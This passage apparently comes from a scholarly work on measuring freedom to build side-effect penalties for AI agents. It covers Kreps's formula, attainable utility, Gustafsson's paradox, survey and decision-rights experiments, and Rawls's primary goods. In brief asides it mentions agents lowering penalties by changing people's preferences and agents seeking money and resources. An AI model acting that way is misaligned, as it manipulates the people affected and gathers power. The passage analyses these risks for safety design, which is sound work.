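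This works only if adaptation does not change those separate rankings. Costella discusses deeper adaptation, such as when a woman in a conservative society comes to think a miniskirt is worse than a long dress in every respect. The miniskirt then adds nothing to her self-expression, though having the option might still add to her freedom. Costella treats this as a separate problem that the proposal does not solve.

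A simpler precaution for an agent is to set the tastes and their weights before it acts and not change them afterwards. It then can't reduce its penalty by changing people's minds. But the penalty also wouldn't reflect changes of mind the agent didn't cause, and fixing the list doesn't undo any adaptation that has already happened. If the railway closed twenty years ago, a survey today may find few train lovers.

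### One formula for most of the measures

All the measures below are weighted sums of the best value a menu offers under each taste. They differ only in the tastes and weights they use.

| Measure | Tastes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect utility | The person's own preference | 1 |
| Counting | One per option, worth 1 for that option and 0 for the rest | 1 each |
| Attribute scores | One per attribute, worth 1 for options that have it and 0 for the rest | The weight of the attribute |
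| Kreps's formula | Any utilities | μ(s) |
| Attainable utility | The auxiliary reward functions | 1/m each |

Kreps's formula can also be turned into attribute scores. The car lover values every option at 2 or more, adds 7 for any car and adds another 1 for the red one. The train lover values every option at 3 or more and adds 7 for the train. Multiplying these amounts by 0.6 and 0.4 gives the following attribute weights:

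- any way of getting to work: 2.4
- by car: 4.2
- red: 0.6
- by rail: 2.8

They add up to 10, and closing the railway removes 2.8, as before. The same method works for any list of tastes, so a designer who writes down attribute weights has in effect listed possible people. This is also another example of different lists producing the same values. Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999) derives Kreps's formula as an expected value. According to Dekel and colleagues, Nehring allows only tastes with two levels of utility, like those for attributes, and only one list fits under that restriction.

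The shared formula rules out some ways of turning a count into a penalty. Under any single taste, a new option can't add more value to a larger menu than to a smaller menu it contains, because the larger menu's best option is already at least as good. The plain count and its logarithm obey this rule, but the square of the count breaks it, because each new option raises the square by more than the previous one did.

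Attainable utility fits this approach because each reward function represents a possible taste, so averaging over the functions means averaging over tastes. The menu is the set of futures open to the agent, not to the resident. The penalties differ in how they treat changes in attainable utility.

Suppose a third plan closes the railway and replaces the red car with a better one, worth 15 to the car lover and 3 to the train lover. The train lover loses 7 and the car lover gains 5. Multiplied by the weights, that is a loss of 2.8 and a gain of 3. There are three ways to score it:

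- Kreps's formula sets the gain against the loss, so the menu's value rises from 10 to 10.2 and there is no penalty.
- A truncated penalty counts only the loss, 2.8.
- An absolute penalty, as in the original version of attainable utility, adds the two together for a total of 5.8.

Setting gains against losses makes sense for someone like Foster's Jill, who is unsure what she will want and can accept the gamble for herself. But the resident may already know what they want. If they are a train lover, they lose the train, and the gain goes to a car lover who exists only in the agent's list. A truncated penalty avoids this by not letting one possible resident's gain offset another's loss. If every weight is positive, the penalty is zero exactly when no taste on the list is worse off, meaning that the new menu offers at least as much effective freedom as the baseline. Otherwise, the weights affect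 only the size of the penalty.

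## Is freedom valuable in itself or only for what it leads to?

Under Kreps's formula, an option has value only if the resident might turn out to want it. If the construction agent becomes certain that the resident will always take the train, the formula assigns both cars zero value, and the agent can disable them without a penalty. Some people would say the resident has lost nothing. Others would say the resident has lost something, even though their commute is the same, because they used to choose the train and now have to take it.

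People disagree about what kind of value freedom has. Freedom has *instrumental* value if it helps a person get something else, such as a better way of getting to work. It has *intrinsic* value if it is worth having for its own sake. Hardly anyone denies that freedom has instrumental value, since people with more options tend to end up with better outcomes.

Sen's best-known example of the intrinsic value of freedom compares two people who are both starving. One has no choice, while the other is fasting for religious reasons and could eat instead. Sen thinks the person who is fasting is better off, but indirect utility, which depends only on the best option available, rates them equally. Sen also mentions a possible reply, that the two outcomes differ because one person is fasting and the other is merely starving. Gustafsson (2019), who retells the example in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic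 Value of Freedom of Choice*, answers that this only moves the information about what each person could have done into the description of the outcome, where it still explains why one of them is better off.

Carter adds a further category, *non-specific* value. Intropi (2025) explains in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* that the freedom to travel abroad has value because of what it is a freedom to do, but may also have value simply as a freedom, whatever its content. Prisoners on the day of their release seem glad to be free, not only glad that they can now do particular things. Non-specific value doesn't have to be intrinsic. Carter argues that because we can't know exactly what we will want, having more freedom makes it more likely that we will be able to get it. On this argument, an option is valuable for what it might lead to, even if nobody knows what that is.

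### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. He sets out five conditions that he thinks would have to hold if it did, and proves that they can't all hold.

The conditions rely on the difference between preferences that a rational person *may* have and those that every rational person *must* have. A rational person may prefer to buy insurance, because it reduces risk, or to skip it, because that saves money. But every rational person must prefer getting the same insurance free to either of these. In the list below, "better" and "as good" refer only to the intrinsic value of the freedom a menu offers, not to how good its options are.

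- **The value of rational diversity:** if a rational person may prefer x to y and may also prefer y to x, then {x, y} is better than {x}. So {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, even for someone who would buy in any case.
- **The insignificance of dominated options:** adding options doesn't make a menu better if the menu already has something that every rational person must prefer to all of them. So {buy, free} is no better than {free}.
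- **The harmlessness of expansions:** adding options never makes a menu worse.
- **The parity of no-choice situations:** no menu with a single option is better than another, which is the anonymity axiom applied to value.
- **Transitivity:** "at least as good as" is transitive, like any freedom ranking.

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {free}, because expansions are harmless. It is no better than {free}, because buying and skipping are dominated. So the two menus are equally good.
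2. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, again because expansions are harmless.
3. {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, because rational people may differ about which to choose.
4. By transitivity, {free} is better than {buy}. But each has only one option, so by parity neither can be better.

The proof's only factual assumption is that there are cases in which rational people may disagree about two options but must all prefer a third. Such cases are common. In Sugden's example, the options are a painful dental operation, one with side effects, and one with neither drawback.

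A side-effect penalty needs a number for every menu, and ranking menus by number is always transitive, so any score a designer uses must break one of the other four conditions. Several measures from the earlier chapters break different ones. For Kreps's formula, the table assumes two equally likely tastes. Buying is worth 6 and skipping 2 under the first taste, these values are swapped under the second, and free insurance is worth 10 under both.

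| Score | {buy} | {free} | {buy, skip} | {buy, skip, free} | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Insignificance of dominated options |
| Number of options that are best for some rational person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Harmlessness of expansions |
| Kreps's formula | 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | Parity of no-choice situations |
| The same score for every menu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Value of rational diversity |

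Gustafsson chooses the last row, which drops the value of rational diversity. That is the only condition implying that some menus differ in intrinsic value, so without it the other four can all hold if every menu has zero intrinsic value. He concludes that if freedom of choice is valuable, it is valuable only as a means. He would not object to Kreps's formula, which violates parity because it measures how good the outcome is likely to be.

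### Ways out of the paradox

Thomas Hurka would reject the insignificance of dominated options, because he thinks making a difference to the world is an ideal worth pursuing for itself. On this view, someone with ten options can be responsible for turning down nine of them, which someone with only the best option can't. Gustafsson replies with the case of an employee whose boss offers, without pressure, to let her cut her own salary to any lower amount. Hurka's view implies that her being able to refuse all these pay cuts is good in itself, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

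He also has an argument that doesn't depend on examples. Adding two more free policies to {free} shouldn't make the menu better if they differ from the first in no way that a rational person would care about. Nor should making those two worse, until one is the policy you have to pay for and the other is no policy at all. So {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free}. Hurka could reject the first step, since even a person choosing among three equivalent policies turns two of them down. But he would then have to say that a shop improves its customers' freedom in a way that matters by stocking a second shelf of the same tins.

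Others might deny that adding options is harmless. If freedom matters because it lets people make choices that could rationally go either way, then adding free insurance takes away valuable freedom, because it leaves only one sensible choice. Gustafsson considers a case where the free insurance is only slightly better than whatever a person would otherwise have chosen. On this view, the menu without the insurance offers much more valuable freedom, yet it would be strange to say that gaining another good option makes people worse off overall. The view avoids that conclusion only if the tiny improvement in the outcome outweighs the large loss of freedom, which Gustafsson says "does not add up".

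Nearly forty years earlier, Jones and Sugden (1982) had found a similar conflict between anonymity and reasonable preferences in *Evaluating choice*, like the one in the example of walking and hopping home. In their example, a prisoner learns that the guards will no longer lock the cells at night but will shoot anyone who goes out. If adding "stay in the cell" to {get shot} makes the menu's freedom more valuable, the same reasoning makes {stay in the cell} better than {get shot}, although each has one option. Gustafsson thinks someone who believes freedom is intrinsically valuable can easily answer this version. Staying alive is a great improvement for the prisoner, but a choice made under threat of death is a poor example of valuable freedom, so the gain may lie entirely in the outcome. That reply doesn't work against his own condition, which applies only where rational people could choose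 either option.

Jones and Sugden thought that people mix up two concepts, and did not conclude that freedom lacks intrinsic value. One concept is how many different reasonable preferences a menu can satisfy, and the other is how significant a choice it requires the person to make. Each condition seems right under one of the concepts. In the insurance example, parity fails under the first concept because {free} satisfies everybody and {buy} doesn't. The harmlessness of expansions fails under the second because adding free insurance to {buy, skip} turns a serious decision into a trivial one.

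Gustafsson replies that even if there are several kinds of intrinsic value, we can ask about their total, and the five conditions should hold for that total. This is his weakest reply. If {free} scores higher than {buy} on one part of the total and the same on the other, its total is higher, which breaks parity. Someone who accepts both concepts therefore has a reason to deny that the conditions apply to the total. Gustafsson would have to insist that the first concept isn't about freedom of choice.

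Sen compares being ordered to read *Cymbeline*, which you would have chosen anyway, with being ordered to read the reminiscences of a matinee idol. He calls it absurd to say that you are equally unfree in both cases. Gustafsson answers that you have no freedom of choice in either, and that Sen is using "freedom" more widely, to include the freedom to lead the life you would choose. If so, Gustafsson's paradox does not apply to that wider freedom.

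### What 4,902 people thought of hospital menus

The standard economic view gives freedom only instrumental value, and economists had little evidence on whether people agree. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read about two identical men, Mr. Green and Mr. Yellow, who need the same minor operation and four days in hospital. Each man's insurance plan lets him choose from a different list of hospitals. Each hospital has separate percentage ratings for staff and comfort, and the choice doesn't affect the patient's health.

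In each of 15 comparisons, respondents said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and whose plan was better, all things considered. Suppose a respondent says that Mr. Yellow has more freedom and the better plan, but that Mr. Green's best hospital is at least as good as any of Mr. Yellow's. Ferreira and colleagues count this as a sign that the respondent values freedom for its own sake, because the extra freedom didn't give Mr. Yellow a better hospital.

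They also compared each person's answers with 23 ranking rules from the literature and assigned the person to the rule that fitted best, allowing for some mistakes. When people judged freedom, 68% followed a rule based on the size of the menu, including 38% who only counted the hospitals and 20% who counted first and used quality to break ties. Only 3% followed rules based on the preferences a reasonable person might have, which many theorists favour. When people judged the plans overall, about 37% followed a rule based on the best hospital and 16% a rule based on size. Size-based rules were the most common way to judge freedom in every country, from 57% of people in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal.

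Most people use Pattanaik and Xu's naive rule to judge freedom, but far fewer use it to judge what is good for somebody. Respondents agreed less about whether people with only one option are equally free. When one man could use only a hospital rated 80% for both staff and comfort, and the other only a hospital rated 60% for both, 55% of respondents said the men were equally free and 42% said the man with the better hospital had more freedom.

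Of the respondents who faced at least one conflict between freedom and the best hospital, 85% gave an answer that showed intrinsic value at least once. They did so in 48% of these conflicts. The most useful comparisons for Gustafsson's argument add a hospital that is worse than one already on the list:

| Hospitals on the shorter list (staff/comfort) | Hospital added | Longer list gives more freedom | Longer list is the better plan | Shorter list is the better plan |
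|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/90 and 71/89 | 68/88 | 67% | 41% | 15% |
| 70/90 and 71/89 | 60/60 | 64% | 36% | 19% |
| 70/90 and 71/89 | 20/30 | 55% | 25% | 28% |
| 80/75 and 95/95 | 71/89 | 68% | 25% | 11% |

Most people thought that adding a hospital nobody should pick to the list still increased freedom. But Gustafsson's condition is about value, and in every row most people agreed with him that the longer list was no better as a plan. Between a quarter and two-fifths disagreed. The 48% is higher than these shares partly because it excludes everyone who saw no extra freedom in the longer list.

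Preference for flexibility can't explain these answers, because a patient who changes his mind would still have no reason to want the 20/30 hospital. Ferreira and colleagues considered whether respondents thought a longer list was more likely to include a hospital close to home, but that is also a poor reason to value such a bad hospital. The design is also limited because respondents judged for strangers and had nothing at stake. They always answered the question about freedom before the one about the plans, which may have prompted them to give freedom some weight. Ferreira and colleagues describe the answers as policy preferences, and the answers don't show what people would give up to have more options themselves. In an earlier laboratory experiment by two of the same researchers, people who chose for themselves valued a menu less than its best option alone, perhaps because they feared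 making a mistake.

### Paying to keep control

Experiments with real money have tested the related question of whether people value the right to make a decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed the main method. One participant, the principal, can choose one of two projects and how much effort to put into it. Effort sets the chance of success and costs money. The principal can instead let a second participant, the delegate, make both choices and pay for the effort. The principal names the minimum effort they would accept, and the delegate takes over only if the delegate's chosen effort meets that minimum.

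*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020) gives an example of a principal who can either choose a project or let a delegate choose. The principal's project pays the principal 180 if it succeeds and 100 if it fails. With an effort of 60%, which costs 36, the principal earns 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 112 on average. The delegate would choose another project, which pays the principal 140 or 100. If the delegate's effort were 30%, the principal would also earn 112 on average, at no cost, so a principal who cares only about average earnings should accept any effort of 30% or more. The principal in the example demands at least 40%, which would bring in 116 on average, and so is prepared to give up as much as 4, or 3.6% of 112, to keep the decision.

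A principal might also demand more because they dislike risk. To rule this out, the second half of the experiment turns each person's own decisions into two lotteries, one with the payoffs from keeping control and one with the payoffs from delegating at the minimum effort. Nobody delegates in this part, and each person states the smallest sure payment they would take in place of each lottery. If they value the delegation lottery more, they must have wanted extra compensation for giving up control, and the difference measures what control was worth to them.

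Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their instrumental benefits. Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment in a study with 210 participants and found no significant difference from the original results for individuals. They also had pairs decide together. On average, pairs valued decision rights as much as individuals did, but pairs who communicated well often placed no significant value on them, while pairs in conflict valued them about twice as much as individuals did. In the published version, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

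Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, used experiments in France and Japan to study why people value making decisions themselves. In some versions the delegate was a computer program, so keeping the decision gave nobody power over another person. People in both countries still valued control. Of self-reliance, power and independence from others, only self-reliance was a significant motive. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found pairs of lotteries between which each participant was indifferent, then asked what they would pay for the right to choose between them. The right couldn't improve the outcome, yet on average people paid for it, and they paid more when the stakes and the risk were high.

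These experiments are stronger evidence than the survey, because people gave up their own money. But they measure how much people value making a decision themselves, which is closer to Sen's process aspect of freedom than to the number of options. They give an agent a reason not to choose the train for the resident, even if that would be the correct choice. They are weaker evidence that a resident who makes the choice would mind having two options instead of three.

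### What the resident's cars are worth

Suppose first that freedom has only instrumental value. The agent starts with the weights from the example of the two tastes, 0.6 for the car lover and 0.4 for the train lover, and watches how the resident travels. A train lover always takes the train, while a car lover takes it, say, one day in five. Each day the resident takes the train multiplies the odds that they are a train lover by five.

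| Days watched, all by train | Weight on the train lover | Loss from disabling both cars | Loss from closing the railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.9995 | 0.004 | 7.0 |

After a week at work, the agent incurs almost no penalty for disabling both cars. As it learns the resident's goal, the penalty for closing off options that goal doesn't need disappears, and the penalty for interfering with the goal rises. Dominated options, such as the blue car while the red one works, have no value at any stage.

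The agent should rarely be this confident, even on the instrumental view. If the train doesn't run one day in fifty, and driving on that day is worth 3 more than staying at home, the cars are worth another 0.06 a day. Carter's argument from ignorance applies more generally, because the resident may come to want things nobody has listed. A designer could respond by setting a minimum weight on every taste, for example 0.05, so that disabling both cars would always carry a loss of at least 0.4.

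Intropi adds another reason to keep the cars. We have more reason to believe that people endorse what they do if they could have done something else. Once the agent has disabled both cars, even car lovers take the train every day, so the agent can't learn what the resident prefers by watching, or notice if that preference changes. Losing the alternatives may even cause the change. Intropi builds on the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's claim that people are less likely to endorse something good when they have no choice about it, and gives the example of a person who comes to despise family gatherings at Christmas because the family locks the door. Olsaretti accepts that this empirical claim has exceptions, since most people would be glad to be well fed even if they had no choice.

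Now suppose that freedom also has intrinsic value. The penalty then needs a second term, which doesn't depend on what the agent has learned:

penalty = loss in Kreps's formula + κ · loss in freedom

Here κ is the value of one unit of freedom for its own sake. According to the value of rational diversity, {red car, train} offers better freedom than {train} because rational people may prefer either. Disabling both cars is therefore a loss even though this resident always takes the train. If freedom is the number of options, the loss is 2κ. If the two cars count as one option because nobody has a reason to care about the colour, the loss is κ, and disabling only the blue car causes no loss.

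A designer who adds this term has to decide which of Gustafsson's conditions to break. Sen mentions a second car that is just like the first except for a defective gearbox. An agent that counts options gets a penalty for towing the second car away. An agent that counts only the options that are best for some reasonable person avoids this penalty, but it gets one for adding an option that everybody prefers to the others, a problem it shares with Bervoets and Gravel's ranking.

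If the second term were dropped and the weights stayed at 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the agent learned, the penalty would always be 4.8 for disabling both cars and 2.8 for closing the railway. An agent that had watched the resident take the train every day for a year would still choose to close the railway over disabling the cars. Learned weights with a separate term for freedom avoid this, although fixed weights might seem easier and the problem of adaptive preferences also seemed to recommend them. With κ at 0.5 and the cars counted as one option, the penalties after five days are about 0.5 for disabling both cars and about 7.5 for closing the railway.

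If Gustafsson is right, κ should be zero. The survey and the experiments don't refute him, because people can be wrong about what is valuable in itself. But an agent meant to protect the resident's interests may not need to settle the question. If the resident minds losing the cars, for whatever reason, the loss makes their life worse by their own standards, and a formula that values only the journey to work leaves that out.

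The evidence suggests that κ should be small. In the hospital survey, Ferreira and colleagues offered one plan with a single hospital rated 81/92 and another with three hospitals, each slightly worse. Only 29% preferred the plan with three, and the share fell to 16% when the three were much worse. If people feel the same way about getting to work, most would think a modest improvement in the resident's train service made up for losing both cars. An agent that offered nothing in return would still incur a penalty.

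## Can a list of all-purpose goods measure freedom?

The measures so far all start from the resident's menu, so somebody has to list the options, judge how similar they are or guess at the resident's tastes. Rawls instead compared people by their holdings of *primary goods*, a short list of things such as rights and income that help with almost any plan of life, and did not ask what each person meant to do with them. Two residents with the same rights and income count as equally well placed, even if one wants to collect stamps and the other to climb mountains.

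Income shows why such a list might work. If prices and the goods on sale stay the same, a resident whose income rises from 400 to 500 a week can still buy everything they could before, and more. Because the new menu contains the old one, even set inclusion ranks it higher, whatever the resident likes. Rawls's list extends this idea to things that money can't buy, such as the right to speak freely.

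### The list and its two justifications

In 1971 Rawls listed rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. His later work sorts the goods into five kinds:

- basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities
- the powers that go with offices and positions of authority
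- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning public facts, such as equal citizenship, that help people to feel that they matter

The last item covers the public facts and leaves out the feeling itself, because Rawls wanted a list that anyone could check from outside.

Rawls first justified these goods by arguing that a rational person wants them whatever else they want. People's final aims differ, but nearly any plan requires some liberty, opportunity and money. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society in an "original position", where they don't know their own talents, class or aims. They still know that they would rather have more primary goods than fewer, and this is enough for them to choose the rules. The construction agent knows about as much about the resident as these people know about themselves.

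This has counterexamples as a claim about what people want, since some monks do not want more money. Rawls later admitted that his book was ambiguous on the point, and from 1980 he argued instead that citizens need primary goods to exercise two abilities, a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is worthwhile in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people choosing the rules know they have a fundamental interest in exercising these abilities, whatever their aims turn out to be. On this account, a monk who doesn't want money still needs liberty of conscience, and something to live on if he loses his faith.

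Rawls also considered basing the list on the beliefs people in a society actually hold, by taking a kind of average of what their followers would need, but he rejected this. The method is close to averaging over tastes and has the same weakness, because a small sect would count for as little as a train lover with a weight of 0.01. His own list starts from what all citizens need, so it does not change when beliefs gain or lose followers.

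### Why leave people's aims out?

Citizens use the measure to settle claims against one another, and Rawls thought comparisons of happiness leave too much room for bias and self-interest. People can agree on who has more income or fewer rights, but not on whose plan of life is going better, still less on whose plan is worth more.

A list of all-purpose goods also raises a question of fairness. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, imagines one person who is satisfied with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without fine old clarets and plovers' eggs. If the two have the same income, Rawls counts them as equally well off. He assumes that people can adjust their aims to their means, so an expensive taste doesn't entitle anyone to a larger share.

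An agent that uses such a list can't lower its penalty by changing what people want. If the railway closes and half of the train lovers come to prefer driving, their holdings stay the same. The penalty also doesn't fall as the agent becomes more confident about what people want. After the agent had watched the resident take the train for five days, Kreps's formula put the loss from disabling both cars at almost nothing, but the cars are still worth as much money as on the first day.

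Rawls called it irrational to advance one end over another just because it "can be more accurately estimated". But he kept hard-to-measure things off the list where he could, and preferred to leave out physical pain. He was willing to add leisure, so that people who surf all day off Malibu don't count as the worst-off group for having no income. If a standard working day leaves 16 hours of leisure, people who do no work have eight hours more, and Rawls treats those extra hours as equal in value to the goods of the worst-off people who do work.

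### The index problem

We can rank two people by a list of goods if one has more of every good than the other. But if one has more income and the other holds a more powerful office, somebody has to decide how much income a given amount of power is worth. So Rawls needed an *index*, a single ranking of bundles of goods, to say who is worst off.

Rawls thought three features of his theory made it easier to build an index of primary goods. Basic liberties and fair opportunities come first and are equal for everyone, so nobody has to weigh them against money. We need an exact index only for the worst-off group, since better-off people usually have more of everything. For that group, we can ask which combination of goods a typical member would rationally prefer. Rawls conceded that this last step relies on intuition.

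Arrow was not persuaded. With more than one primary good, he wrote, weighing them is in principle as difficult as comparing people's satisfaction, the problem that the list was meant to avoid. If everything could be reduced to one good, utilitarians, who want to maximise total satisfaction, could use the same shortcut. He gave the case of a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. Equal income doesn't make the two equal, and adding health to the list means deciding how much health is worth how much money. (That people turn the same goods into very different lives is also Sen's main objection to Rawls.)

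*Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey 2006) describes a dilemma, posed by the philosopher Richard Arneson, about how to weight the goods on the list. If everyone's goods get the same weights, people with unusual preferences can complain that somebody else's idea of a good life determines how well off they are judged to be. If each person's own preferences set the weights, the measure depends on preferences after all.

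Fleurbaey also shows that even the easy case, where one person has more of everything, conflicts with respecting preferences. Suppose that Ann would give up one level of office for an extra 1,000 a year, while Ben would want 20,000. Each might be in either of two situations:

| Person | Income (thousands) | Level of office | Score against a reference bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, well paid | 50 | 1 | 1.59 |
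| Ann, powerful | 21 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Ben, well paid | 51 | 2 | 1.30 |
| Ben, powerful | 20 | 5 | 1.71 |

Ignore the last column for now, and compare the situations one pair at a time:

1. Powerful Ann is better off than powerful Ben, because she has more of both goods.
2. Powerful Ben is better off than well-paid Ben, by his own preferences.
3. Well-paid Ben is better off than well-paid Ann, because he has more of both goods.
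4. Well-paid Ann is better off than powerful Ann, by her own preferences.

The two principles therefore imply that powerful Ann is better off than herself, which is a contradiction. Fleurbaey proves that an index can fully satisfy both principles only if everyone ranks the bundles in the same way. The same conflict arises when people have menus instead of bundles, so measuring opportunities directly doesn't remove it.

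His solution is to choose a reference bundle and ask what multiple of it each person would find exactly as good as what they have. The last column uses a bundle of 30,000 in income and two levels of office. Well-paid Ann values her situation at 51 and the reference bundle at 32, so she scores 51/32, or 1.59. This removes the circle, but powerful Ann now ranks below powerful Ben despite having more of both goods. The ranking also depends on the reference bundle. If it contained only income, well-paid Ben would rank above well-paid Ann instead of below her. An agent would also need to know each person's preferences between goods, which is much of the information it was trying to avoid needing.

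Others gave up the single ranking or accepted a crude one. In 1979, Gibbard's *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* replaced the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, which leaves some people unranked relative to each other. In 1988, the economist Douglas Blair found that the only ways of combining goods into an index that fit Rawls's argument were simple and unattractive, with some goods mattering vastly more than others. The clearest example is a strict order of priority. If office always came before income, no salary could make up for losing even the most minor office.

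Rawls was willing to put liberty first in this way, but not office. His case for liberty is disputed. Arrow points out that it rests on the factual claim that people above a certain level of wealth would not trade any liberty for more money. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, complains that Rawls stipulates the priority "with very little ground".

Rawls's considered answer, which Fleurbaey quotes, was that the index is not meant to measure anything psychological accurately, and that building it is "a moral and practical problem". This is a good answer for citizens, who can argue about the weights and vote on them, but it doesn't give a designer any numbers. In *Measuring freedom*, Ferretti (2022) separates deciding which exchanges between goods are acceptable from finding out which are feasible. He suggests that the worst-off people probably have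 most freedom when they have a balanced combination of goods, though he thinks this needs more evidence.

The simplest version of Rawls's theory barely needs an index. Once liberties and opportunities are equal, the worst-off people are those with the least income and wealth. But the measure is then just money, and it works only in a society that has already secured everything else on the list.

### Does the list favour some ways of life?

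Money is more useful to someone who wants to start a business than to someone who wants to live in a village where everyone shares everything. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Rawls's book in 1973, objected that primary goods are not equally valuable for all conceptions of a good life and that Rawls's ideal society leans towards individualism. Adina Schwartz made a similar objection the same year, using the example of a socialist who believes wealth beyond a modest level gets in the way of living well.

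Rawls replied that the goods are meant to be fair to citizens, not to balance their conceptions of the good. He argued that any set of institutions encourages some ways of life and discourages others, and cited Isaiah Berlin's view that no social world is without loss. The disappearance of a way of life is unjust only if the conditions that caused it were unjust. Rawls also wanted to leave room for religious communities that withdraw from the modern world. He would require only that their children learn such things as their civic rights, including that leaving the faith is not a crime, and become able to support themselves.

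This is a reasonable defence of a constitution, because a society has to have some institutions and can't suit everyone, but it is a weaker defence of an AI agent's penalty. Suppose the construction agent can route a main road through the village or around it. The road through the village would raise every villager's income by a tenth but make their shared life impossible. Measured by the list of goods, the villagers would gain. But the agent doesn't have to choose among ways of life, since it can go around the village or ask the villagers.

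### The railway, the blue car and the taxi

Measured by Rawls's list, Plan P causes the resident no loss. Closing the railway doesn't change their income, rights or office, and they keep their legal freedom of movement because nobody forbids them to travel. Plan Q disables the blue car, which is part of their wealth, so if the car is worth 8,000, the loss is 8,000. An index of these goods therefore ranks Plan Q as worse, whereas counting options left the two plans tied and measures that took account of similarity or tastes mostly ranked Plan P as worse.

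Income is a proxy for a person's set of options only while the things on sale stay the same. After the closure, the resident has as much money as before but can no longer buy a train ticket.

Rawls counts public goods and services, such as clean air and health care, as part of people's income and wealth, so a designer could include the railway too. The designer would then have to put a price on it. One option is each resident's share of the running costs, say 300 a year. Another is the cost of replacing each resident's train journeys with taxis, which might be 5,000 a year for a daily passenger and nothing for somebody who never takes the train. The first figure doesn't measure what the railway does for people, and the second depends on how they like to travel. Rawls's "background of diverse opportunities" could also cover a railway that gives people access to jobs, although a resident with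 two cars could reach most of those jobs without it.

The attribute weights missed the loss to the taxi driver who needs a blue car, but a list that includes income can count it. An agent that forecasts incomes would record the driver's lost earnings without knowing why the colour mattered.

### What AI researchers have taken from Rawls

AI researchers have made less use of Rawls's list of primary goods than of his rule that inequalities are allowed only if they benefit the people who have the least. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) observes that researchers on fair algorithms chose to put this rule into practice. It adds that income and wealth play the central role in applying the rule, so critics treat primary goods as a single quantity even though the list has several.

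*Measuring the right thing* (2025) applies Rawls to a bank that uses an algorithm to grant loans. It chooses among conflicting definitions of fairness by asking which best tracks the financial effect on the worst-off group. Simulation studies found that the most costly mistake for applicants is a loan they can't pay back, so the bank should look at how those mistakes are distributed. It therefore measures an error rate, chosen because it tracks money. Wrongly refusing someone a loan takes away an opportunity, which is also on Rawls's list, but doesn't affect this error rate.

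The learning agents in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) gather berries in a simulated world and can eat them or throw them to one another. An agent gets an extra reward of 0.4 if the well-being of the worst-off agent improves, −0.4 if it could have brought about an improvement but chose to do something else, and 0 otherwise. This reward isn't an index of goods either. It also differs from most side-effect penalties, which treat doing nothing as harmless, because an agent that does nothing can lose reward for failing to help.

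*Artificial Persons* (2026) does use the full list, but to ask whether AI systems could be members of a just society. It argues that an AI without feelings could still benefit from primary goods, because the goods are defined by their usefulness for pursuing some conception of the good. A designer who accepted this would have to decide whether the agent's side-effect penalty should count the agent's own goods. One reason for caution is that safety researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek many of the same means, such as money and resources.

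### A penalty built from the list

None of these proposals adds up several primary goods, but a designer could do so in the form of the earlier penalties:

penalty = Σ w · max(fall in the good, 0)

The sum is over the goods on the list, each with a weight w, and the fall is measured against the baseline. The designer needs at most five weights, instead of one for every state or attribute. Much of the information is in public records, such as property registers and pay data, so the people affected could check and dispute the agent's figures. Because gains don't count, the agent can't offset the penalty for silencing somebody by paying them.

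The weights are still a problem. Rawls's strict priority for liberty would settle how to weigh liberty against the other goods, but it works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Closing a street for a day has a tiny chance of obstructing a lawful protest. If no amount of income can outweigh any loss of liberty, however unlikely, the agent should never close a street, and it may end up doing nothing. The designer could have the agent ignore risks below a threshold, such as one in a thousand, but the list doesn't help in choosing that threshold.

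A designer who doesn't want to choose weights could have the agent stop and ask whenever any good on the list would fall. This rule would protect the resident's blue car and the taxi driver's earnings without the agent knowing what either of them wants. But it would let the agent close the railway without asking anyone, so it can only supplement a measure of what people are able to do.

Rawls's index covers what people in each social position can expect over a whole life, and it was never meant for single decisions like this one. As Arrow notes, Rawls's principles apply to the choice of social institutions, not to particular allocations. The index suits an AI system that helps to set taxes or run a benefits office better than one that builds roads. An AI that does tax or benefits work changes people's incomes and legal entitlements directly, so most of the harm it could do would at least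 affect goods on the list.

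## What can a person do with the goods they have?

Two people who hold the same goods get the same score on Rawls's list. Suppose the resident has a neighbour with the same income, rights, cars and train service, but the neighbour can't see well enough to drive. If the construction agent closes the railway under plan P, the resident can still drive to work, but the neighbour has no way to get there. If it disables both households' blue cars under plan Q, the neighbour's journey doesn't change. Yet on Rawls's list, plan Q is worse for both of them, because each household loses a car worth 8,000, while plan P takes away none of the goods on the list.

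### Equal goods, unequal freedom

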